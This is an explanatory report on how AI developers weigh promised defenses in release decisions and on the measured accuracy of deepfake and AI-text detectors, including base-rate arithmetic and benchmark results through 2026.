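# Promised Countermeasures to Generative AI: What Arrived, What Did Not, and What Release Decisions Can Count On

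## What does it mean to count on a defense that does not exist yet?

Countermeasures to generative AI are technical and organizational defenses meant to reduce the harm people can do with generators, the models that produce text, images, audio or video. Some work on the content. A post-hoc detector is software that classifies content as generated or not from the content alone. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator adds as it produces content, and the holder of a secret key can read it later. Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin that travels with the file; the main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. Other countermeasures work on platforms and accounts, such as automated moderation of harmful posts and detection of bots (accounts run by software).

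When a new capability appears, the defense against it is often weak or missing, and researchers, companies or governments say that a better one is coming. A developer deciding whether to release a model must then judge how much to count on it.

### The release decision

Before releasing a model, the developer estimates how much harm it could do and compares the estimate with a release threshold, the level of capability or estimated risk above which the developer will withhold the model or release it only with restrictions. Most published thresholds describe capabilities. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most severe risks, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

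A model that crosses such a line may still be acceptable to release, because the developer may have defenses. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first assesses inherent risk, meaning what the model could contribute to severe harm with no mitigations. It then applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Between the two assessments, the developer credits its defenses, meaning that it lowers its estimate of the release's risk because of them.

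A developer deciding whether to release a model may count on a defense that already works or on one it expects to arrive later. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) separates the two for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. The third step covers existing defenses, such as email filters that catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. The fifth covers how defenses will evolve in response, for example through better detectors of disinformation. Future hardening is improvement of this kind, which is expected but absent on the day of the decision.

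A hypothetical company estimates that fraudsters would use its voice-cloning model to steal $50 million a year. It will release the model only if that estimate is below $20 million. Banks already call customers back before large transfers, and the company estimates that these calls stop half the thefts, which leaves $25 million. Because this defense is already in place, the company can check its estimate against the banks' fraud records. Phone carriers have also announced a detector of cloned voices for next year, which should stop half of the remaining thefts. If the company counts the detector, its estimate falls to $12.5 million and it releases the model.

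The company can also give the detector partial credit by multiplying the expected saving by the probability that the detector arrives and works. Estimated thefts then fall to the $20 million threshold at a probability of 40%, and at any lower probability the company does not release the model. The company cannot get that probability by testing the model, because it is a judgment about carriers, engineers and fraudsters. Until the carriers switch the detector on, thefts run at $25 million a year, which is above the threshold whatever probability the company has chosen.

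Written policies differ in how much room they leave for planned safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company judges residual risk based on the safeguards it has implemented, adds safety margins, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, has signatories describe both implemented and planned measures. Describing a planned measure does not necessarily mean lowering a risk estimate because of it.

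These policies deal mostly with safeguards that the developer controls, like refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Other organizations control detectors on social platforms and labels that a newsroom can read. OpenAI left persuasion outside its 2025 thresholds because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The company kept its usage rules and misuse investigations, but also wrote that many of the challenges need societal solutions and pointed to its work on C2PA. Much of the protection against harms like these depends on organizations that take no part in the release decision.

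### Four tests of a promise

A promised countermeasure deserves the credit that a developer gave it in advance only if someone built it, the organizations that were supposed to use it deployed it, it worked in real use, and it kept working after attackers adapted. Different people decide the outcome at each stage.

Engineers can settle the first test with a prototype and a good result on a laboratory dataset. Deployment is a decision about money, convenience and responsibility, and the people who make it may gain little from the defense. Defenses can be expensive to run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI has a computing overhead of about 20%. Some defenses also do little until nearly everyone adopts them. For example, a fraudster can avoid one voice generator's watermark by using another generator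 that has none. Google says some of its own mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection.

Detectors face harder material in real use than in the laboratory. Items in circulation may have been compressed, cropped or played through a phone's loudspeaker, and they may come from generators that the detector's builders never saw. Coverage is also a problem. Kapoor and colleagues discuss sexual imagery altered or generated without the consent of the person shown. Large platforms can remove such images, and a nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across several of them, but misuse can continue on smaller anonymous services, in encrypted channels or on the dark web. A filter could therefore work on every platform that runs it and still fail to prevent much of the harm.

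The last test is whether a defense keeps working after attackers adapt to it. Someone who can query a detector freely can keep altering a fake until it passes. Success in the first months is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work in its third year, especially if few attackers had reason to try hard at the start.

A defense that one company planned for its own products met some of the tests more clearly than others. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, keeps a log of changes to its safety policy, and an October 2024 entry describes safeguards against catastrophic misuse that its teams were still building. The plan had four layers: access controls, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers that examine the answers afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its restrictions). Anthropic called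 the descriptions non-binding. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers and access controls among the protections the company already has and promises to maintain or improve them. At least those parts of the plan passed the first two tests. On the fourth, Anthropic writes that it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". This was a favorable case for delivery, since the company that made the plan also built the safeguards and ran the product.

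A promised defense that must pass four stages may have only an even chance of succeeding, or less, even when people are fairly confident about each stage. To use invented figures, suppose the company with the voice model thinks the carriers' detector has an 80% chance of passing each test, given that it passed the one before. The chance that it passes all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, just over the 40% that the release needs. At 75% per stage, the chance drops to about 32%, which is too low for the release.

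Promises are harder to score when a defense arrives late or only in part. If a detector arrives three years after the generator, it passes the first test and may be useful from then on, but it did nothing for people defrauded in the meantime. A watermark that one company applies to images but not to text passes the second test only for images. Such cases need a record of what arrived, when, and for whom, because a verdict of "kept" or "broken" would leave out those details.

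### How to read a detector's accuracy

For detectors, the third and fourth tests depend on a few measures of error. A detector typically gives each item a score and flags those that score above a cut-off chosen by its operator. The true positive rate is the share of fake or harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine or harmless items that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

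Researchers often summarize a detector's performance over all possible cut-offs with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can mislead anyone who has to run the detector at one particular cut-off. One detector might score 80% of fakes above every genuine item and scatter the rest at random among the genuine ones. Its AUC is 0.9, and it can catch 80% of fakes without any false alarms. A second detector might score 10% of genuine items above every fake and the rest below every fake. Its AUC is also 0.9, but it catches no fakes until the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of genuine items. A platform with millions of honest users could deploy only the first.

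Neither the AUC nor the two error rates take account of how common fakes are. That is the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact fake or harmful, and it decides how far anyone can trust an alarm. Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, and run it on 100,000 items of which 1% are fake. There are 1,000 fakes, and it catches 900. There are 99,000 genuine items, and it flags 990. Of its 1,890 alarms, 900 are right, or about 48%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

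(base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

The same detector looks very different as the base rate changes:

| Share of items that are fake | Fakes caught, per 100,000 items | Genuine items flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
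| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A laboratory dataset that is half fake corresponds to the top row, while a platform where fakes are rare sits near the bottom. Operators can therefore find that most alarms are wrong even if the builders reported their results honestly and the software has not changed.

When 1% of items are fake, catching more of them barely makes a detector's alarms more reliable. If a detector caught every fake but still flagged 1% of genuine items, only about half of its alarms would be correct. A detector that caught 90% of fakes could flag only about one in a thousand genuine items if nine in ten of its alarms were to be correct.

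Whether 48% is good enough depends on what people do after an alarm. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that an item is fake from 1% to 48%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. That is useful for choosing which items a human should review, but it would be a poor basis for automatically closing accounts or accusing students of cheating, since more than half of those affected would be innocent. If attackers adapt and get half of the previously caught fakes past the detector, the true positive rate falls to 45%, the false alarm rate stays the same, and only 31% of alarms are correct.

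In a release estimate, a detector that "catches 90% of fakes" would count as removing 90% of the harm only if the harm were spread evenly across the fakes, the detection rate held outside the laboratory, and someone acted on every alarm in time.

### Why past promises bear on the next release

The company with the voice model needs a probability for its detector. It can study the project's prototype, the carriers' budgets and the announced date. It can also look at a reference class, a set of similar past cases, to see how often defenses of this kind arrived, worked and lasted. The project's own documents will be most informative about the first test. They will be much less informative about whether carriers will pay for the system in two years or how fraudsters will respond, and earlier cases may be the best evidence available on those questions. The reference class has to include defenses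 that kept pace, such as spam filtering and card-fraud detection, because selecting only failures would determine the answer in advance.

The sixth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework is to state uncertainties and assumptions, including assumptions about how quickly attackers adapt and how well new defenses will work. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they assessed had left the risk analysis incomplete. In their own assessment of automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. That judgment depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defense. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and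 develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use such models too, so this does not show that they have lost, but the 2024 assumption about the balance between attack and defense needs checking again.

How much harm a wrong forecast does depends on the kind of release. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can restrict or withdraw a model when a promised defense fails to appear. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so if the developer was counting on a detector that never arrives, the model stays in circulation without it. Users can also keep changing the model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), later fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken the model's protections, and comparing it with existing tools on the day of release does not establish how much harm will follow.

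## Did deepfake detectors keep up with the generators?

Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings that AI has fabricated or altered, usually to show someone doing or saying something they never did or said. Governments and companies were paying for detectors well before most people could make a convincing fake, so detection has had longer than most countermeasures to show results. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started its Media Forensics program in the mid-2010s. The agency described digital imagery as favoring the manipulator, and it wanted to offset that advantage with software that would automatically check the integrity of a picture or video. A successor program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), aimed to detect falsified media, trace its source and judge whether someone had made it for malicious ends.

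Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several universities. According to Kahn (2020), the company hired more than 3,000 actors, produced 115,000 ten-second videos, altered about 85% of them and offered $1 million in prizes. In a 2020 statement that HSToday reposted, Facebook wrote that the effort would "help everyone better assess the legitimacy of content they see online". More than 2,000 participants submitted over 35,000 models.

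The most accurate model on the public test set classified 82.56% of videos correctly. Facebook then ran the entries on a hidden set, where the winner, a model by Selim Seferbekov, classified 65.18% correctly. These figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy any one detector lost. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports that Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public set and that the next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Facebook's researchers noted that models with good public scores also tended to do best on the hidden set, and Fortune (2020) reported that they took this as a sign the techniques would work in the real world. In a field that large, 37th is still near the top, so the rankings carried over fairly well even though the accuracy did not.

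Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that the company would use the findings to improve its existing detection, according to VentureBeat. Engadget cautioned readers not to expect the winning models on Facebook's own systems soon.

### What a detector learns

Engineers build a detector by showing a neural network many items labeled genuine or fake and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The network will use any difference that separates them, including ones that have little to do with forgery.

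Much of the early training material for detectors was face swaps. A face-swap program generates a new face and blends it into a genuine frame, which can leave a seam. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) lists four traces that SBI, a well-known detector, looks for: misaligned facial features, a blending boundary, mismatched color, and inconsistent frequencies (the mix of fine and coarse detail in an image). SBI's developers trained it on blends of altered copies of single genuine photos, without any existing deepfakes, so that it would learn the marks of blending and not the artifacts specific to one generator. Other detectors compare successive video frames to find flicker or unnatural facial motion. Audio detectors examine the waveform, or a map of its frequencies over time, for artifacts of speech synthesis.

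These cues depend on how a particular generation of tools works. A program that generates a whole scene from a text description doesn't paste a face into a real frame, so there is no seam to find. For speech, *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize (2025)* argues that the remaining differences between real and synthetic audio vary from one setting to another. If that is right, detectors have little stable signal to learn, and training them on a handful of extra datasets will not fix the problem.

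Simple image processing can also erase a cue. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six open-source detectors on them. SBI reached an AUC of 0.96 on the SimSwap images but only 0.76 on the Inswapper images, where four of the six detectors scored below 0.60. When Pirogov and Artemev shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels, SBI's AUC fell to 0.39 for SimSwap and 0.34 for Inswapper, which means it usually rated a shrunken fake as more genuine than a real photo. The researchers altered only the fakes, so the test measures what an attacker can achieve by resizing an image, not what happens when a platform compresses everything its users upload.

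Detector performance also depended on which photographs the fakes were made from. Another detector, MAT, had an AUC of 0.99 on SimSwap fakes made from one collection of faces and 0.49 on those made from another.

### Fakes that people had shared

Tests on laboratory images do not show how well detectors work on fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, on social media or through the nonprofit checking site TrueMedia.org. The items came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. People often submitted items because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an average social media feed.

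The team ran three open-source detectors for each medium, as their developers had released them, and reported that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Each fall is a percentage of the detector's AUC on the test data from the paper that introduced it. For example, the audio detector RawNet2 went from 0.99 to 0.53, a fall of about 46%. The averages calculated from the published scores match the reported ones for audio and images, but the video average is about 41%, not 50%.

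Percentages like these also understate the decline, because a detector that guesses at random still has an AUC of 0.5. The three audio detectors fell from 0.99 or above to an average of 0.51 on the new material. No open-source detector for any medium exceeded 0.63 on that material.

Commercial tools did much better. The best reached an AUC of 0.79 on video, 0.90 on images and 0.93 on audio. The audio result probably overstates their accuracy, because when the team could not trace a recording's source, it labeled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it and it also had audible signs of being fake.

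No commercial tool reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a lower bound for human forensic analysts. They didn't test any analysts, but inferred this number from their own labelers, who disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items that the team double-checked. The labelers could also search for original footage and read fact-checks, while the tools analyzed only the file.

In a collection where about 61% of the images were fake, the best image tool caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of genuine images. At that rate, only about 40% of its alarms would be right on a platform where 1% of images are fake.

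Forgers could exploit the causes of some failures. Even after further training on part of the collection, the audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, and they missed more fakes. Adding music is a common step in making fake clips. Video detectors did badly when only some of the faces in a scene were fake, or when the forger had changed an object or a place instead of a face.

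Results were similar for political fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated since 2018, mostly about US politics. The best of twelve academic detectors reached an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Three detectors from DARPA's SemaFor program did worse on images, with AUCs of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.30. At its standard cut-off, one of them classified 99% of the fake images as genuine.

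Lin and colleagues suggest that the SemaFor detectors were trained on output from a narrow range of generators and may not have been updated after the program ended. They add that the poor results don't mean the detectors were badly designed, since many such tools were built to catch one type of generator under controlled conditions. Three detectors are also a small sample of a large research program. Still, these detectors came from a program meant to catch falsified media, and a few years later they were close to useless on political fakes.

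In this collection, 86% of the images and 82% of the videos are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would be right that often. Four of the nine commercial image tools beat that baseline, led by Reality Defender at 94%, but none of the three commercial video tools did. Four other image tools scored below 65%, while several companies in this market advertise accuracy above 98%.

### Choosing the cut-off in advance

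One of the commercial video tools, from Hive Moderation, had an AUC of 0.78 but missed 66% of the fake videos. Its scores separated fake from genuine videos fairly well, but its standard cut-off was wrong for these videos. Operators have to choose a cut-off before they know which items are fake, a step that academic tests often skip.

Audio researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Finding that cut-off requires knowing which recordings are fake, which nobody knows in real use.

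In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested five detectors trained on the same laboratory dataset on two collections of social media recordings, using several cut-offs fixed in advance. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalizes both misses and false alarms. On celebrity recordings from a collection published in 2022, the strongest detector scored 91% with the cut-off chosen using the correct answers, and between 65% and 88% with cut-offs fixed in advance, depending on the rule for setting them.

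On SocialDF, a 2025 collection that comes mainly from Instagram, no cut-off made the detectors work well. The best result was about 53% whether or not the researchers used the correct labels to choose the cut-off, because fake and genuine recordings received similar scores. At the cut-off where the error rates for fake and genuine recordings were equal, the best detector got 38% of each wrong. When Schäfer and Steinebach ran three of the detectors on whole recordings with a cut-off of 50% probability, all three classified every recording as genuine. Labeling may explain some of these errors, since SocialDF labels whole videos and a clip with a swapped face and a real voice could count as fake audio.

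### Newer video generators and human viewers

The hardest of these tests for video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026), started from 271 genuine five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. A language model described each clip. Seven video generators, all released between July 2025 and March 2026, then produced 2,420 matching fakes from the descriptions or from a clip's first frame.

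Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces. The best was GenD-PE, which two of the benchmark's authors had helped develop. It reached an AUC of 0.70 across all the videos. Another detector had an AUC of 0.94 on a recent face-swap benchmark but 0.50 on this one. One detector's AUC on videos from the generator Grok Imagine was 0.14, which means it usually rated generated clips as more genuine than real ones. The tests left out commercial detectors and sound, so a tool that checks the voice or whether the lips match the speech might do better.

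They also showed muted clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The viewers recognized 53% of the fakes, which the paper describes as near chance, but they called only 24% of the genuine clips fake. They were therefore about twice as likely to suspect a fake as a genuine clip. That difference disappeared when LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, and viewers called the result fake 25% of the time. Several detectors did comparatively well on those clips, with AUCs of about 0.8, so they were picking up traces that people cannot see.

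People do somewhat better with voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech (2026)* reports on 1,768 participants. Median accuracy was about 67% for most of them, while self-rated IT experts reached 72%. Accuracy was lower on genuine speech than on most kinds of fake speech, which suggests that many listeners now doubt real recordings.

### What high scores had measured

If a detector scores above 0.9 in one paper and near 0.5 in the next, the first test may have measured something other than skill at spotting forgeries. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked this with a deliberately simple method in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*. They took general-purpose video, image and speech models that had not been trained to detect deepfakes, left them unchanged, and fitted a linear classifier, which does little more than compute a weighted sum of a model's internal features.

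On AIGVDBench, a video benchmark with 31 generators, the simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.885. The best specialized detector reached 0.898, but the classifier beat eight of the top ten. On a benchmark of face images, the classifier scored 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the best specialized detector. On a standard audio test, its equal error rate was 4.8%, compared with 4.0% for the best single system.

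Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of the medium. The results could also mean that general features are good at exposing fakes, since the video classifier was trained on fakes from only one generator and did well on most of the others. But its average score hid weak results on some generators, including an AUC of 0.63 on videos from Wan and 0.66 on those from Pika. The audio version caught only 39% of the fakes from one speech system. Fakes also tended to be easier to catch when they came from generators whose output resembled the training fakes. A benchmark with many such generators will therefore produce high scores that are a poor guide to how a detector will do on a new one.

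Other 2026 work points to more ways in which test conditions shape the result:

- *FakeI2V-Bench (2026)* covers eight video detectors. Some scored above 0.90 on general video and about 0.50 on face datasets.
- *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors? (2026)* reports that the way researchers resize and crop images can shift results for a single generator by up to 0.38 in AUC.

### How far paid tools and retraining close the gap

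Open-source detectors, used as their developers released them, did not keep up. The tests on real fakes give a better account of paid products, especially for images and audio:

| Test material | Best AUC, open or academic detector as released | Best AUC, paid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged by users in 2024 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Audio flagged by users in 2024 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Video flagged by users in 2024 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
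| Political images, 2018–2025 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Political videos, 2018–2025 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Videos from 2025–2026 generators | 0.70 | not tested |

Among the paid tools, ChatGPT running GPT-5, a general-purpose model, performed best on political material. Lin and colleagues note that many paid models of this kind can search the web. That would help with a fake that journalists have already exposed, but much less in the first hours after a new one appears.

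Much of the vendors' advantage seems to come from more recent training data. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, the best video AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio AUC from 0.58 to 0.92, about level with the paid tools. Image detectors gained only 4.5% on average. The training and test data both dated from 2024, so the experiment did not test how long the gains would last.

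Retraining a detector on clips from one new generator sometimes helps it detect clips from others. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on a small set of clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. It reached 0.93 or more on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, and clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72. Someone maintaining a detector could not easily have predicted which of the three to choose.

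UMBC's *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* summarizes a study in which adding noise, compression and other simulated damage to the training audio improved detection only modestly. Adding recordings from actual fraudulent advertisements improved it significantly. Defenders can collect such recordings only after the fraud has begun, so the most useful training samples may be the hardest to get early.

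Some of the best results of 2026 are for audio. In Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, tools from Resemble AI and Aurigin AI both exceeded 96% accuracy, although Podonos is a commercial evaluator. For images, *VendorBench-100 (2026)* shows that Neural Defend and Reality Defender caught most fakes with few false alarms, on a test set that was 79% fake. In the same test, TruthScan and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no genuine images as fake but missed a substantial share of the fakes.

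A detector can catch nearly every fake and still raise many false alarms. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection (2026)* describes a detector, entered in a 2026 audio competition, that caught every fake made by the other participants, including fakes from types of generator absent from its training data. The 2020 Challenge entries lacked that kind of generalization. On one set of genuine recordings, however, the detector raised false alarms 11.25% of the time. If a phone carrier used it on calls of which 1% had cloned voices, and it caught every fake and raised false alarms at that same rate, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

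## Can software tell AI-written text from human writing?

A text detector has less to examine than a fake-video detector, which can look for seams and flicker. Text has only words, and a person could have chosen any of them. According to Fortune (2025), people who use AI writing tools heavily have recognized AI text accurately in studies, but few people have that skill and individual judgments vary. Institutions that must check large amounts of text therefore use software.

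### Two ways to score a text

One method measures how predictable a text is to a language model. At each point in the text, the model computes the probability of the word that actually comes next. If the N words have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N).

A text has a perplexity of 4 if a language model gives every word a probability of one in four. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a chatbot wrote the text. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested twelve detectors on more than 6 million generated texts, reported average perplexities of 9.1 for human writing, 5.0 for GPT-4 and 3.4 for ChatGPT. But text from a version of the open model MPT without chat training averaged 14.0, so perplexity alone would suggest that a human wrote it.

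Some tools add a second measure. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across a text. The open-source detector Binoculars divides perplexity by a baseline calculated from two language models, which helps correct for unusual topics.

The other method is to train a classifier on examples. OpenAI collected pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic and trained a language model to tell them apart (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). Because both texts share a topic, the classifier has to rely on differences in the writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, is also a trained classifier and uses no perplexity score. Its developers repeatedly search for human texts that it misclassifies and train it on those, a technique called hard-negative mining.

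### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released its classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, only about 24% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and that people could edit AI text to evade it. The company also said it was unclear whether detection would have an advantage in the long term. On July 20, less than six months after the launch, it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy and said it was researching better provenance techniques for text, a category that includes watermarks.

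Other detectors from that period wrongly flagged some writers' work far more often than others'. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

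Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether plain vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose to 57%. An honest writer could therefore look more human to a detector by letting an AI edit the essay. Cheats could exploit the same weakness. After ChatGPT revised its own admissions essays for style, the detectors caught at most 13% of them. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the 61% figure applies to those tools and not to text detection in general.

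### Unfamiliar generators and edited text

Dugan and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts (except ZeroGPT, which could not get below 17%), then counted how many AI texts it caught. The best detector overall, Originality.ai, caught 85% of the AI texts.

Results depended heavily on which model had written the text. A detector trained only on GPT-2 output caught 96% of GPT-2 texts but only 34% of GPT-4 texts. GPTZero caught at least 97% of texts from ChatGPT and GPT-4 but only 25% of those from MPT without chat training. The generator's settings also mattered. Turning on an option in open models that discourages repeated words lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. Binoculars caught every news article GPT-4 wrote at one setting but only 0.1% of those Mistral wrote at another.

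Simple edits defeated some detectors and left others unaffected. Changing individual characters in ways a reader would hardly notice cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85% to 9%, while GPTZero's stayed at 66%. Replacing some words with synonyms cut Binoculars' rate from 80% to 44%. But automatic paraphrasing raised Originality.ai's rate to 97%, so someone who did not know which detector a school used could easily make detection more likely. Dugan and colleagues opposed any disciplinary use of detectors until the field had better standards for evaluating them.

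Developers have since dealt with part of this problem. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector that cleans up a text before analyzing it, which makes character-level edits largely ineffective. AI-written text that has been reworded remains difficult to detect.

Predictability scores, on the other hand, have become less reliable. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite passages from US federal agencies and ran Binoculars and a similar tool, Fast-DetectGPT, on the results. On rewrites by 2026 models, the two tools had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, worse than guessing. The prompt asked for an exaggerated AI style and required the content to stay the same, so the test is weak evidence about essays that a model writes from scratch. Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark in which the same two tools detected 91% to 94% of directly generated text but only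 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 passages in six genres, all written by people before 2020, and had four language models write a matching version of each. They also ran the AI passages through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. The table shows the worst result for Pangram and GPTZero at each passage length, across genres and source models.

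| Passages (average length of the human ones) | Human text flagged: Pangram | Human text flagged: GPTZero | AI text missed: Pangram | AI text missed: GPTZero | Humanized text missed: Pangram | Humanized text missed: GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (790–970 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% | 77% |
| News and blogs (200–460 words) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 59% |
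| Product and restaurant reviews (80–130 words) | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 68% |

For unaltered text, the researchers had used the correct answers to choose a separate cut-off for each genre, which overstates every detector's accuracy. With a single cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones, depending on the source model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 3% of the AI ones. Originality.ai, the third tool, flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

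Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Among restaurant reviews of that length, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written reviews and missed up to 7% of AI-written ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.3% and missed up to 20%.

Jabarian and Imas also examined how the tools would perform for an institution that limits false accusations. When at most 0.5% of human passages could be wrongly flagged, Pangram missed fewer than 0.4% of AI passages and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had apparently given its top score to about 0.7% of the human passages, so any cut-off that flagged AI passages would also have flagged those and exceeded the limit.

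Later tests also found low error rates, but a small test cannot show that a rate is very low. If a detector makes no errors on n human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, so their false positive rates could be as high as about 1.5%. Epoch AI found no false positives when it ran Pangram on 495 human passages, which lowers the limit for Pangram to about 0.6%.

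The largest of these tests reduces the uncertainty much further. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with general-purpose models that were asked who wrote each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the authors works for Pangram, and the team left out human texts whose origin it doubted, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on messier material. Among news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram had labeled human, the general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5%, but nobody could verify who had written them.

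As language models have improved, they have become better at detecting AI-written text as well as producing it. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Language models are also cheap to use. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

For student writing, the most realistic evidence comes from 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used the essays from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of these applicants and Pangram 0.3%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. These rates include only firm verdicts of AI authorship. Including GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised its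 false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

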